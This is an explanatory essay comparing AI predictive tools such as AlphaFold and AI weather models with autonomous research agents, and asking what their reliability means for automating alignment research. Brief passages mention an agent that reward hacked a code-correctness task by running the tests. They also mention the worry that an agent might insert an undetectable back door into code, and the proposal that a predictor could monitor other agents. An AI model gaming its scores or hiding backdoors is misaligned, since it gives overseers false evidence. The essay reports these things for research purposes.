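# Autonomous research agents and predictive tools in science: which has been more reliable, and what it means for alignment research

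## Predictive tools, research agents and how to judge their results

AI systems take part in scientific research in two main ways. Some only answer a question that a person has set. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Others do the research themselves, choosing hypotheses, running experiments, analysing the results and writing them up. Both kinds have been used in several sciences, and the cases differ a good deal in how many results held up when checked.

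The difference now matters in practice for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides this research into experiments, conceptual work on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. AI models already help to build their successors, and many people in the field want AI to speed up alignment research as well. They have to decide whether to use systems that only answer questions or agents that do the research. Alignment research is too young to have much of a record with either, so most of the evidence has to come from other sciences.

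### The two plans

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads the group that wants a system for answering questions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One component would generate theories that could account for the available data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, gives a simple example in *The Case for Scientist AI*: the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the output is 0.05. In research, Scientist AI would assign probabilities to rival theories and propose experiments likely to reduce the uncertainty between them. People would carry out the experiments and add the results to the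 data, and the cycle would repeat. Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to help human scientists find out whether anyone can build a safe agent more intelligent than people, and if so how. They would not trust an ordinary agent with that question, since it might propose code with a back door that nobody could detect.

OpenAI and Anthropic are building agents to do research, including alignment research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it expects could work on alignment too. Anthropic has tried the idea on a small scale in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), where copies of its model Claude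 propose, test and analyse alignment methods. The aim is to speed up research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that safety research has to keep pace now that AI has begun to build AI.

The plans are at different stages. LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other AI systems. Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to LawZero, but so far Scientist AI has no scientific results to check. Evidence for that plan therefore has to come from narrower systems such as AlphaFold, which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of progress without agents.

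### Four questions about any system

People use the words "tool" and "agent" loosely, so it helps to ask who chooses the problem, who acts, who checks the output, and who writes the report.

A predictive tool is an AI system that estimates the answer to a question and takes no further steps. People choose the question, use the estimate and write the paper. An autonomous research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, running experiments and writing up results. Most current agents are built on a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot that answers queries because it has a goal and tools, breaks the goal into steps, runs several processes at once and corrects errors as it goes.

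Many systems fall between these definitions. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, for example, has a lot of freedom in proposing explanations but none in testing them. A scientist describes a problem, Co-Scientist directs subagents that generate, criticise and rank hypotheses, and the scientist decides which ones to test in the laboratory. Agents can also use predictive tools during their work, including models for protein design and weather forecasting.

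| | AlphaFold | Co-Scientist | Anthropic's automated alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | A person | A person; the system proposes hypotheses | People choose the problem and the score; the agents choose the methods |
| Who acts? | People | People run the laboratory tests | The agents run the experiments |
| Who checks? | Laboratory measurements | Laboratory tests | A scoring program, then people |
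| Who writes the report? | People | The system writes a ranked list; people write the paper | The agents share findings with each other; people write the published account |

Checking should be considered separately from autonomy, because a system at any level of autonomy can be checked well or badly. A checker is whatever is used to decide whether an output is right, such as a measurement, a program, a reviewer or another AI. An agent may work alone for a week and then have its output tested by an almost perfect checker, such as a program that verifies a mathematical proof line by line. A modest predictive tool may have no checker at all, for example if a hospital uses a risk score for years and never compares it with what happened to the patients.

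Both plans for alignment research are also mixtures. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) keep the predictor free of goals and put any agency the system needs into scaffolding, program code around the predictor that people can read and audit. They accept that the predictor could form part of an agentic system, and Bengio, in *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, suggests that it could monitor other people's agents and reject dangerous outputs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to put agency and whether anyone can inspect it.

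### The vocabulary of testing

Ground truth is the independently established answer used to score an output. For the Montreal forecast, it is the rain gauge reading on 1 January 2030. In a blind test, neither the system nor its makers have access to the answers when the system produces its output. For the First Proof challenge of February 2026, for example, mathematicians set ten research problems that they had kept unpublished, so that no AI could have been trained on them.

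Where a blind test is impractical, developers often use held-out data, which they keep from a system during training and tuning and use only to test it. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve an AI model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), then measured the model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Held-out data becomes less reliable once a researcher uses it to choose between methods, because the chosen method probably owes part of its score to luck on that data. Chen and colleagues used theirs to pick methods for some later comparisons, and there they relied on a separate audit, which had played no part in the choice, as the real test.

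Data leakage is a cruder fault, in which information about the test answers gets into a model's training and makes its score too high. This happens when a language model's training data includes a web page with the exam's answer key. Even without leakage, a result may not hold under distribution shift, a difference between the cases used to train or tune a system and the cases on which people use it. For example, one method that Anthropic's agents developed on chat tasks also worked on mathematics but made results worse on computer code.

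Calibration is how closely a system's stated probabilities match how often its statements prove true. In a perfectly calibrated system, they match at every probability, so it rains on about one in twenty of the days given a 0.05 chance of rain. Testing this takes many forecasts, because a single dry day is compatible with both 0.05 and 0.5. A calibrated forecast may still not be useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Calibration doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define an "honest" predictor as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and they allow that it can still be wrong if it lacks data or computing power.

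Systems that work towards a score can also reward hack, which means raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure. One of Anthropic's agents was given the task of predicting whether code was correct, and it instead ran the code against some tests and read off the answer.

### What counts as reliable

The most direct measure of reliability is the share of claims that survive independent checking. Calculating it requires the number of claims tested as well as the number confirmed, because two confirmed hypotheses are impressive out of three but may be chance out of three thousand. Reporting only the best of many attempts also makes results look better than they are. Chen and colleagues admit this about their comparison between agents and human researchers, where the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score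 contained independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point, the top score would be, on average, about 2.6 points above the true value. A fresh test of the winning method removes this bias, so confirmation on new data is much stronger evidence than a high place on a leaderboard.

How long errors take to surface also matters, since people act on results in the meantime. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its formal language and can reject a faulty step as soon as someone submits it. Checking is slower in biology because cells need time to grow and, as Google DeepMind concedes, finding one invented claim deep inside an agent's output can require a scientist with real expertise.

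Accurate confidence estimates can make up for many of a system's errors. If a tool gets one question in five wrong, but all its errors are among the answers it marks as doubtful, a user who discards those answers is left with no errors. AlphaFold reports its confidence in each part of each prediction, so biologists know where to rely on it and where to use another method. Google DeepMind calls calibration an unsolved problem for more open-ended scientific reasoning, which is most of what research agents do.

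A claim can pass every check and still lead to no further work, so another useful test is what people later built on the results, such as new experiments, treatments, theorems or forecasts in daily use. This test comes closest to measuring progress, but it takes years. AlphaFold's main paper dates from 2021, whereas scientists have had little time to build on the work of an agent from 2026, however good that work is.

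### Limits of the comparison

A controlled comparison of predictors and agents would give both the same problems, underlying model, budget and checker, with the system acting in one group and only answering in the other. The record from the sciences is nothing like that, although small pieces of such an experiment exist. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and found similar performance. Because agents did the work in both groups, this comparison tests only the effect of who chooses the direction.

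Famous successes make up too much of the record. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) acknowledges that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI scientist systems, but calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". Many of the anecdotes also come from developers. *Conjecture Machines* draws on interviews with ten Google DeepMind researchers and engineers, who know the systems well but are not neutral about them.

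The tasks also differ, which is probably the more serious difficulty. Zitnik points out that checking a candidate solution is very easy in mathematics and program search, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An agent in mathematics could therefore look more reliable than a predictive tool in medicine for reasons unrelated to autonomy. The same caution applies within alignment research, where Anthropic deliberately gave its agents a problem with a single objective measure of success and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

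Comparisons across years mix up the type of system with the quality of the model inside it. Anthropic's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiment it published in April 2026 and on Claude Opus 4.8 in the one it published in August. At OpenAI, agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July of that year. An agent's mistake from 2024 may be mostly of historical interest if it came from a weak model, but it may well recur with a stronger model if it came from a score the agent could game. Past successes such as AlphaFold's need the same care. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories can measure, whereas Scientist AI would have to estimate the truth of almost any statement, including many that nobody yet knows how to check.

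## AlphaFold and the prediction of protein structures

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does in the cell. Biologists can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that finding a protein's shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, laboratories have deposited the structures they solve in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which now holds about 130,000 different protein structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

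AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins whose structures have not been determined by experiment. Google DeepMind entered the first version in a prediction contest in 2018 and the much more accurate AlphaFold2 in 2020. Both the system and its tests depend on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures. AlphaFold2 was trained on structures from the archive, and researchers can check its predictions against newer ones.

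### From sequence to structure

AlphaFold2 takes as input a protein's amino acid sequence, aligned position by position with related sequences from other organisms. The alignment shows which positions change together across species. These positions are probably close together in the folded protein, because when two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. AlphaFold2 can also use the known structure of a similar protein as a template, but it is nearly as accurate without one.

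Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a calculation in two stages. In the first, a neural network works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue, which is a single amino acid in its place in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of residues and builds up information about how they sit relative to each other. The network has 48 successive blocks, and each passes information between the tables. Some steps work on triangles of residues, because the distances in a real object have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C cannot be 20 ångströms apart. (An ångström, written Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

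The second stage converts the tables into a three-dimensional structure. It treats the residues as separate rigid bodies, starts them all at the same point, and moves and rotates them into position. It also sets the angles of the side chains, the groups of atoms that distinguish one amino acid from another. AlphaFold2 then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it.

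AlphaFold outputs coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue. The score is called pLDDT, short for "predicted local distance difference test".

Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank. They used it to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the experimental structures. Independent testing is especially important because part of AlphaFold2's training data came from an earlier copy of the network.

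### The CASP contest

Since 1994, biologists have compared prediction methods in a blind test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Entrants receive only the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. The organisers also pick proteins that are harder than average, including some with no recognisable relative among the known structures.

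The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one and measure how far the central carbon atom of each residue is from its true position. They then average the percentages of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, as *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains. A prediction with 70% of the atoms within 1 Å, 90% within 2 Å and all of them within 4 Å scores (70 + 90 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 90. CASP assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy, although in this example one residue in ten is more than 2 Å out of place.

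Until 2016, winning teams' average scores rarely passed 40, according to Hill and Stein. The first AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020, with a median of 92.4. Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

AlphaFold2 also led on the hardest proteins, the 23 targets with no recognisable relatives. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports that it had a TM-score of 0.84 on these, compared with 0.61 for the best of the other methods in the comparison. The TM-score is another measure of similarity, on which 1 is a perfect match. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* recounts that, while the entries were still anonymous, the assessor Nick Grishin remarked that this group had either nearly solved the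 folding problem or cheated. Cheating was very hard to believe because the test was blind.

CASP covered only 87 domains (compact units within proteins) that year, so Jumper and colleagues ran a larger test. They used 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had deposited after AlphaFold2's training data ended and that did not closely resemble proteins in the training set. The median error was 1.46 Å. Part of the increase over the CASP error probably comes from scoring whole chains, in which AlphaFold2 can predict each domain correctly but place two of them at the wrong angle to each other.

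### Testing the confidence score

A biologist with a new prediction has no experimental structure to compare it with and has to rely on pLDDT, AlphaFold2's estimate of how well the prediction would score if its local distances were compared with those in the true structure. Jumper and colleagues checked these estimates on 10,795 chains. Chains with an average pLDDT of 90 had a true score of about 88.6 on average, and the match was similarly close across the range. The estimates were therefore well calibrated on average, but the correlation was 0.76, so the true scores of individual proteins varied a good deal around them.

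*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) later reported a more demanding test by an outside group. Where a prediction differs from the deposited structure, the deposited structure might be wrong, so the group compared both with electron density maps for 102 proteins. They made these maps from X-ray measurements without using the deposited structures. The deposited structures fitted the maps much better than AlphaFold2's predictions did, with an average correlation of 0.86 against 0.56. AlphaFold2 had been used in making the maps, so any remaining bias should have favoured its predictions.

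Errors rose steadily as confidence fell:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

The score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones, but even in the top band one residue in ten is in the wrong place. For comparison, when laboratories crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference between matching residues was 0.3 Å. Some of the error comes from whole domains that are slightly shifted or distorted, and some is local. Among side chains that AlphaFold2 predicted with at least moderate confidence, 7% were clearly incompatible with the X-ray data, against 2% for a second crystal structure of the same protein. The rate was also 7% (53 of 733) among residues that the original papers discussed by name, which are the ones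 biologists care about most.

These proteins may have been harder than usual. Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool (2024) of Google DeepMind point out in *AlphaFold two years on* that laboratories had solved them without using a similar structure as a starting point, probably because none was good enough. Their review also covers comparisons in which AlphaFold2 did better. One used nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which measures proteins in solution instead of in crystals. AlphaFold2's prediction fitted the measurements significantly better than the deposited NMR structure for 30% of 904 human proteins, and worse for 2%.

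How much the errors matter depends on the use. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, whose structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, but it could mislead someone designing a drug to fit a small pocket. A cautious user could keep only the residues that score above 90. That would cut the error rate but discard most of the residues in human proteins, since only 36% score that high, compared with 73% in the bacterium *E. coli*.

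### Flexible regions, mutations and bound molecules

Many proteins have stretches that never settle into a fixed shape. AlphaFold2 still returns coordinates for these stretches, but usually with low confidence. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that low confidence scores are among the best available predictors of such disorder, so even a failed structure prediction can help biologists identify it.

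Other weaknesses are harder to spot. Many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, but AlphaFold2 normally returns only one. It also does not model drugs, metal ions or other small molecules attached to a protein, or chemical changes the cell makes to it. Because bound molecules are not part of the input, the confidence score does not show when one is missing. The prediction is sometimes right even so, as with one CASP protein where AlphaFold2 correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion without modelling the ion. Kovalevskiy and colleagues also list the effects of single mutations as a limitation. AlphaFold2 probably predicts these poorly because it relies so heavily on the alignment of related sequences, which changing one amino acid barely alters.

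Google DeepMind built later versions to fill some of these gaps. AlphaFold-Multimer, from 2021, predicts how several proteins fit together. Researchers checked its predictions for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* by chemically linking parts of proteins that lie close together in the cell. Predictions with a confidence above 0.85 (on a scale from 0 to 1) rarely conflicted with the links, while those between 0.55 and 0.85 varied widely in how well they agreed with them.

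AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including most drugs. *AlphaFold* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) reports that scientists have used AlphaFold 3's public server for more than 8 million predictions. That figure measures demand, not accuracy. AlphaFold2's results at CASP are not evidence of AlphaFold 3's accuracy on drugs, because they came from proteins on their own. Predicting where a drug binds is a new task that needs its own blind tests.

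### Experimental work after AlphaFold2

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. If predictions could replace experiments, laboratories should have started solving fewer structures.

The economists Hill and Stein looked for such a fall in the Protein Data Bank. They removed near-duplicates, Covid-19 proteins and non-protein structures, which left 61,638 deposits from 2017 to early 2024. The number per quarter stayed level or rose slightly. Over 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so laboratories were not simply finishing old projects. The average pLDDT of the proteins they solved fell by only about one point, which suggests they did not move much towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

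Journals, including *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*, kept publishing new experimental structures at about the same rate. This suggests that other scientists still wanted them, and that structural biologists weren't just continuing the work they trained for out of preference. One reason is that AlphaFold2 makes errors. Another is that biologists often want to know what shape a protein takes in a particular situation, such as when a drug is attached to it, and they can design an experiment to find out.

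AlphaFold2 did change how laboratories solve structures. About three-quarters of the deposits came from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work back from the scattered pattern to the shape. The pattern lacks the phases of the waves, which researchers need, so they usually start from a similar structure, a technique known as molecular replacement. Before 2021, someone had to have solved a similar protein already. For proteins with no similar solved structure at all, just under half of the crystallography projects used molecular replacement before AlphaFold2, and the share rose by 21 percentage points afterwards. By early 2024, among projects that used the technique on a protein without a close solved relative and named their starting structure, more than half had started from an AlphaFold prediction.

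In *AI in Science*, published by the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biologists. This at first seems to conflict with the steady total. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Lab kept control of the methods and conclusions. The study also found that these researchers' structures tended to be less like known ones. Hassabis and colleagues combined the two findings into a claim of an increase of over 40% in *novel* structures, but the 45–49% refers to structures of every kind.

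Both results can be true, because Ampudia Vicente and Richardson compared groups of researchers while Hill and Stein counted the output of the whole field. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links only 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold2. If AlphaFold2 had raised the output of the researchers behind those structures by 47%, they would have produced about 14 structures without it for every 20.5 they produced with it, and the field's total would have risen by about 7%. An increase that small is easy to miss in quarterly counts that vary anyway.

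The true effect may well be smaller. Productive laboratories may be quicker to adopt new tools, and would then have submitted more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to match similar researchers, but they accept that they cannot establish cause and effect. They also treat citing AlphaFold2 as a sign of using it, which probably overstates use.

### Basic research and early drug discovery

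Most scientists who use protein structures do not solve them. To measure the effect on this wider group, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a database in which curators link each protein to the important papers about it. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2. They left out papers that reported structures, to count only other research, for example on what a protein does or how it contributes to disease.

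They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time. Proteins that already had an experimental structure gained little from a predicted one, whereas proteins without one gained a lot. If papers about the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, AlphaFold2 explains any extra growth in the second group. In simplified form, the model is:

expected papers = exp(α + λ·Unsolved + τ·After + κ·Unsolved·After)

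"Unsolved" is 1 for proteins without an earlier structure and 0 for the rest, and "After" is 1 from 2022 onwards. The term λ measures the original difference between the groups, τ the changes that affected both, and κ the extra change among unsolved proteins. The exponential makes the model compare growth rates instead of numbers of papers, which is fairer here because solved proteins started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each. The two groups followed similar trends from 2017 to 2020, which supports the main assumption.

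Many papers concern several proteins, so Hill and Stein counted papers in three ways. One example is a paper from the laboratory of the biochemist Andrea Pauli. Her team knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions helped them propose that three sperm proteins, including the little-studied Tmem81, form a complex that the egg protein recognises, and they confirmed this by experiment. SwissProt links the paper to eight proteins. Hill and Stein could count it once for each protein, count it as an eighth of a paper for each, or exclude it by counting only papers about a single protein.

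The three methods gave estimates for κ of 0.150, 0.201 and 0.224. The percentage effect is exp(κ) − 1, so research on unsolved proteins rose by 16%, 22% or 25% relative to research on solved ones. These percentages, reported in the paper's introduction, are averages for 2022 to 2024. The effect grew over time, reaching an estimated 35–40% in 2024. The abstract's range of "15 to 40%" appears to cover both the averages and the 2024 estimates. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a short account of the study, gives the two sets of figures separately.

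All of these increases are relative. Under the first counting method, the model's other coefficients imply that the yearly number of papers in the database fell by about 39% for solved proteins and 29% for unsolved ones. Much of this fall may reflect the time curators need to add recent papers. The study therefore gives good evidence that scientists shifted their attention towards unsolved proteins, but it does not measure how much research on them grew in absolute terms. The estimate would also be wrong if curators had caught up faster with papers on one group than on the other.

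Citations support the view that AlphaFold2 caused the shift. By 2024, papers about previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite it than papers about solved ones. The result also held under a stricter definition of "unsolved" that excluded any protein with even a moderately similar solved relative, although the effect fell to 7–17%.

Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They used ChEMBL, a database of published experiments that test whether small molecules act on particular proteins. The estimated effect was 2%, and its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −22% to +34%, so the data cannot rule out a rise as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep much of this work private. If there was in fact no rise, it is probably because companies want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they look for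 drugs against it, and a predicted shape does not provide that. The extra basic research may eventually provide that evidence.

### Familiar and unfamiliar proteins

Sun and colleagues used 245,396 entries in the Protein Data Bank to test whether a system trained on past results might draw scientists back to well-studied areas, where it works best. They counted a structure as novel if nobody had earlier deposited one with a closely similar sequence. Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel structures fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued.

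The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold2 and in proteins that it predicts confidently. This suggests that the tool influenced which proteins researchers chose to study, but researchers working on unfamiliar proteins have more reason to use AlphaFold2, so the pattern among citing papers could arise without any such influence. The decline could also have leveled off for unrelated reasons.

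In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same archive. They compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For a protein fully covered by high-confidence predictions, deposits rose by 41% after the release, and follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. The number of first structures for unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that laboratories solved tended to be close relatives of known proteins. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in new states or with other molecules attached, and fewer from new protein families.

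The two studies disagree partly because their methods differ. Sun and colleagues followed one trend for the whole field, while Mohnen and Gans compared well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, a comparison that can show large shifts even when the total is steady. The studies also define a new protein differently. But both make claims about new structures among well-predicted proteins, and these claims are hard to reconcile. It remains unclear whether AlphaFold2 has broadened experimental work. There is stronger evidence that it has broadened research that uses structures without determining them, where Sun and colleagues, like Hill and Stein, found a shift towards proteins whose structures nobody had solved.

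Future predictive tools will learn from the data laboratories deposit now. If Mohnen and Gans are right, those tools will have better data on how known kinds of protein move and bind, but less data on unfamiliar kinds.

### Predictions as a starting point for experiments

AlphaFold2's most reliable contributions have come where biologists could test a prediction soon after using it. In crystallography the test is almost automatic, because a poor starting structure usually fails to fit the X-ray data. Terwilliger and colleagues tried AlphaFold2's predictions as starting points for 215 structures that laboratories had originally solved by other methods, and the predictions worked for 208.

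Other uses need a separate experiment. One group found a part they could not identify in a fat-transporting complex from mycobacteria. They searched the database of predicted structures for a matching shape, found a candidate protein, LucB, and confirmed in the laboratory that it belonged to the complex. Another group used AlphaFold-Multimer to predict how the protein midnolin captures other proteins for destruction. When they altered or removed the predicted contact region in several of those proteins, midnolin no longer bound to them. Predictions can also expose mistakes in experiments, and in at least one case an AlphaFold prediction helped reveal that a published structure had part of its chain shifted out of place.

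AlphaFold2 gave researchers an inexpensive starting point and a mostly accurate indication of where its predictions might be wrong, but they still relied on experiments to settle whether a prediction was right. Laboratories will never test most of the 200 million predictions in the database, so biologists have only the confidence score to judge those by. That is tolerable because CASP and later comparisons have shown roughly how far to trust the score. Some predictive tools in other fields went into use without comparable testing and did much worse, and it is not obvious that alignment research could set up a contest like CASP.

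## Weather forecasts and medical risk scores

Weather models and medical risk scores are both predictive tools, but their records differ so much that being a predictor can't be enough to make a system reliable. Machine-learning weather models now beat physics-based forecasts on most measures, and forecasting centres run them every day. In medicine, hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis warning score that missed two-thirds of cases in an outside test. A review of early AI models for finding Covid-19 on chest scans judged none fit for clinical use.

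### Forecasting in six-hour steps

A traditional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called an analysis, and solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. A learned model usually starts from the same kind of analysis but replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. Most of the training data comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that combines historical observations with a physics-based model.

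The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a learned model called AIFS. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI weather models over South Asia, describes how it works. AIFS takes in quantities such as temperature, wind and humidity at points on a global grid, and estimates their values six hours later, both at the surface and at 13 levels above it. For longer forecasts, it uses its own output as the next input. A 15-day forecast therefore needs 60 steps, and an error in an early step can affect all the later ones. ECMWF trained the model on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, then tuned it on its own more recent analyses.

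*AIFS* (2024) explains that ECMWF started AIFS after companies including Google, Huawei and NVIDIA built models that beat the leading physics-based systems on many standard scores. After an experimental phase, AIFS went into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% and used roughly a thousand times less energy per forecast. The 20% is a best case, but *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beat the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made).

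On 1 July 2025 ECMWF added an ensemble version, which produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF reports gains of up to 20% for this version too, although its grid is coarser, at 31 km against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. ECMWF also notes that both versions of AIFS still depend on the physics-based system for training data and for the starting point of every forecast.

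Weather forecasting tests a predictive tool every day, much as the CASP contest tested AlphaFold. AIFS's four daily runs produce a total of 240 predicted states of the global atmosphere, and within 15 days ECMWF can compare all of them with the actual weather. The test is also blind, because nobody can train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

A model can have excellent average scores and still fail on the rare days that matter most. Neural networks may do badly in conditions more extreme than any in their training data. Physics-based models should be less prone to this, because the same equations apply on a record-breaking day.

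Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on land outside Antarctica. For each grid cell and calendar month, they took as records the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They found every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can account for many cases because it covers many cells.

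Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over the whole year, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

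Two later studies argue that much of this pattern comes from the kind of forecast tested. All three learned models give a single value, and developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 36 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 38 °C. The best possible forecast of the average is 36 °C. On days that break the record, that forecast is too low by an average of about 3.1 °C, and on days above 40 °C by an average of about 4.7 °C. The errors grow with the margin over the record even though the forecast of the average is perfect. HRES is a single simulation of how the weather might develop, so it isn't pulled towards the average.

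Zhang and colleagues knew that selecting days by their outcome can distort a comparison, so they also counted false alarms and ran a separate test on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record. HRES still performed better. But these checks compare learned models, whose forecasts tend towards the average, with HRES, which is a single simulation. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated every model's forecasts in the same way before scoring them, in an attempt to remove that difference. In most cases, the learned models then had more potential to predict extremes accurately than the physics-based ones.

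Comparing ensembles is a more direct solution, since both kinds then give probabilities. Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, because they train on the same historical data. Two groups published tests of this in October 2026, less than six months later.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, used forecasts for 2022 from two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. They compared these with the IFS ensemble, both in its raw form and after a statistical correction of the kind that weather services routinely apply. One of their measures was the Brier score:

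Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. Because the average covers every day and place, a model can't improve its score by predicting records everywhere.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble |
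|---|---|---|
| IFS, raw | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover lead times from 12 hours to five days. The corrected IFS matched the learned models on missed records, but the learned models still had better Brier scores. They were also better calibrated. Records occurred 1.48 times as often as the raw IFS ensemble predicted, and 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted.

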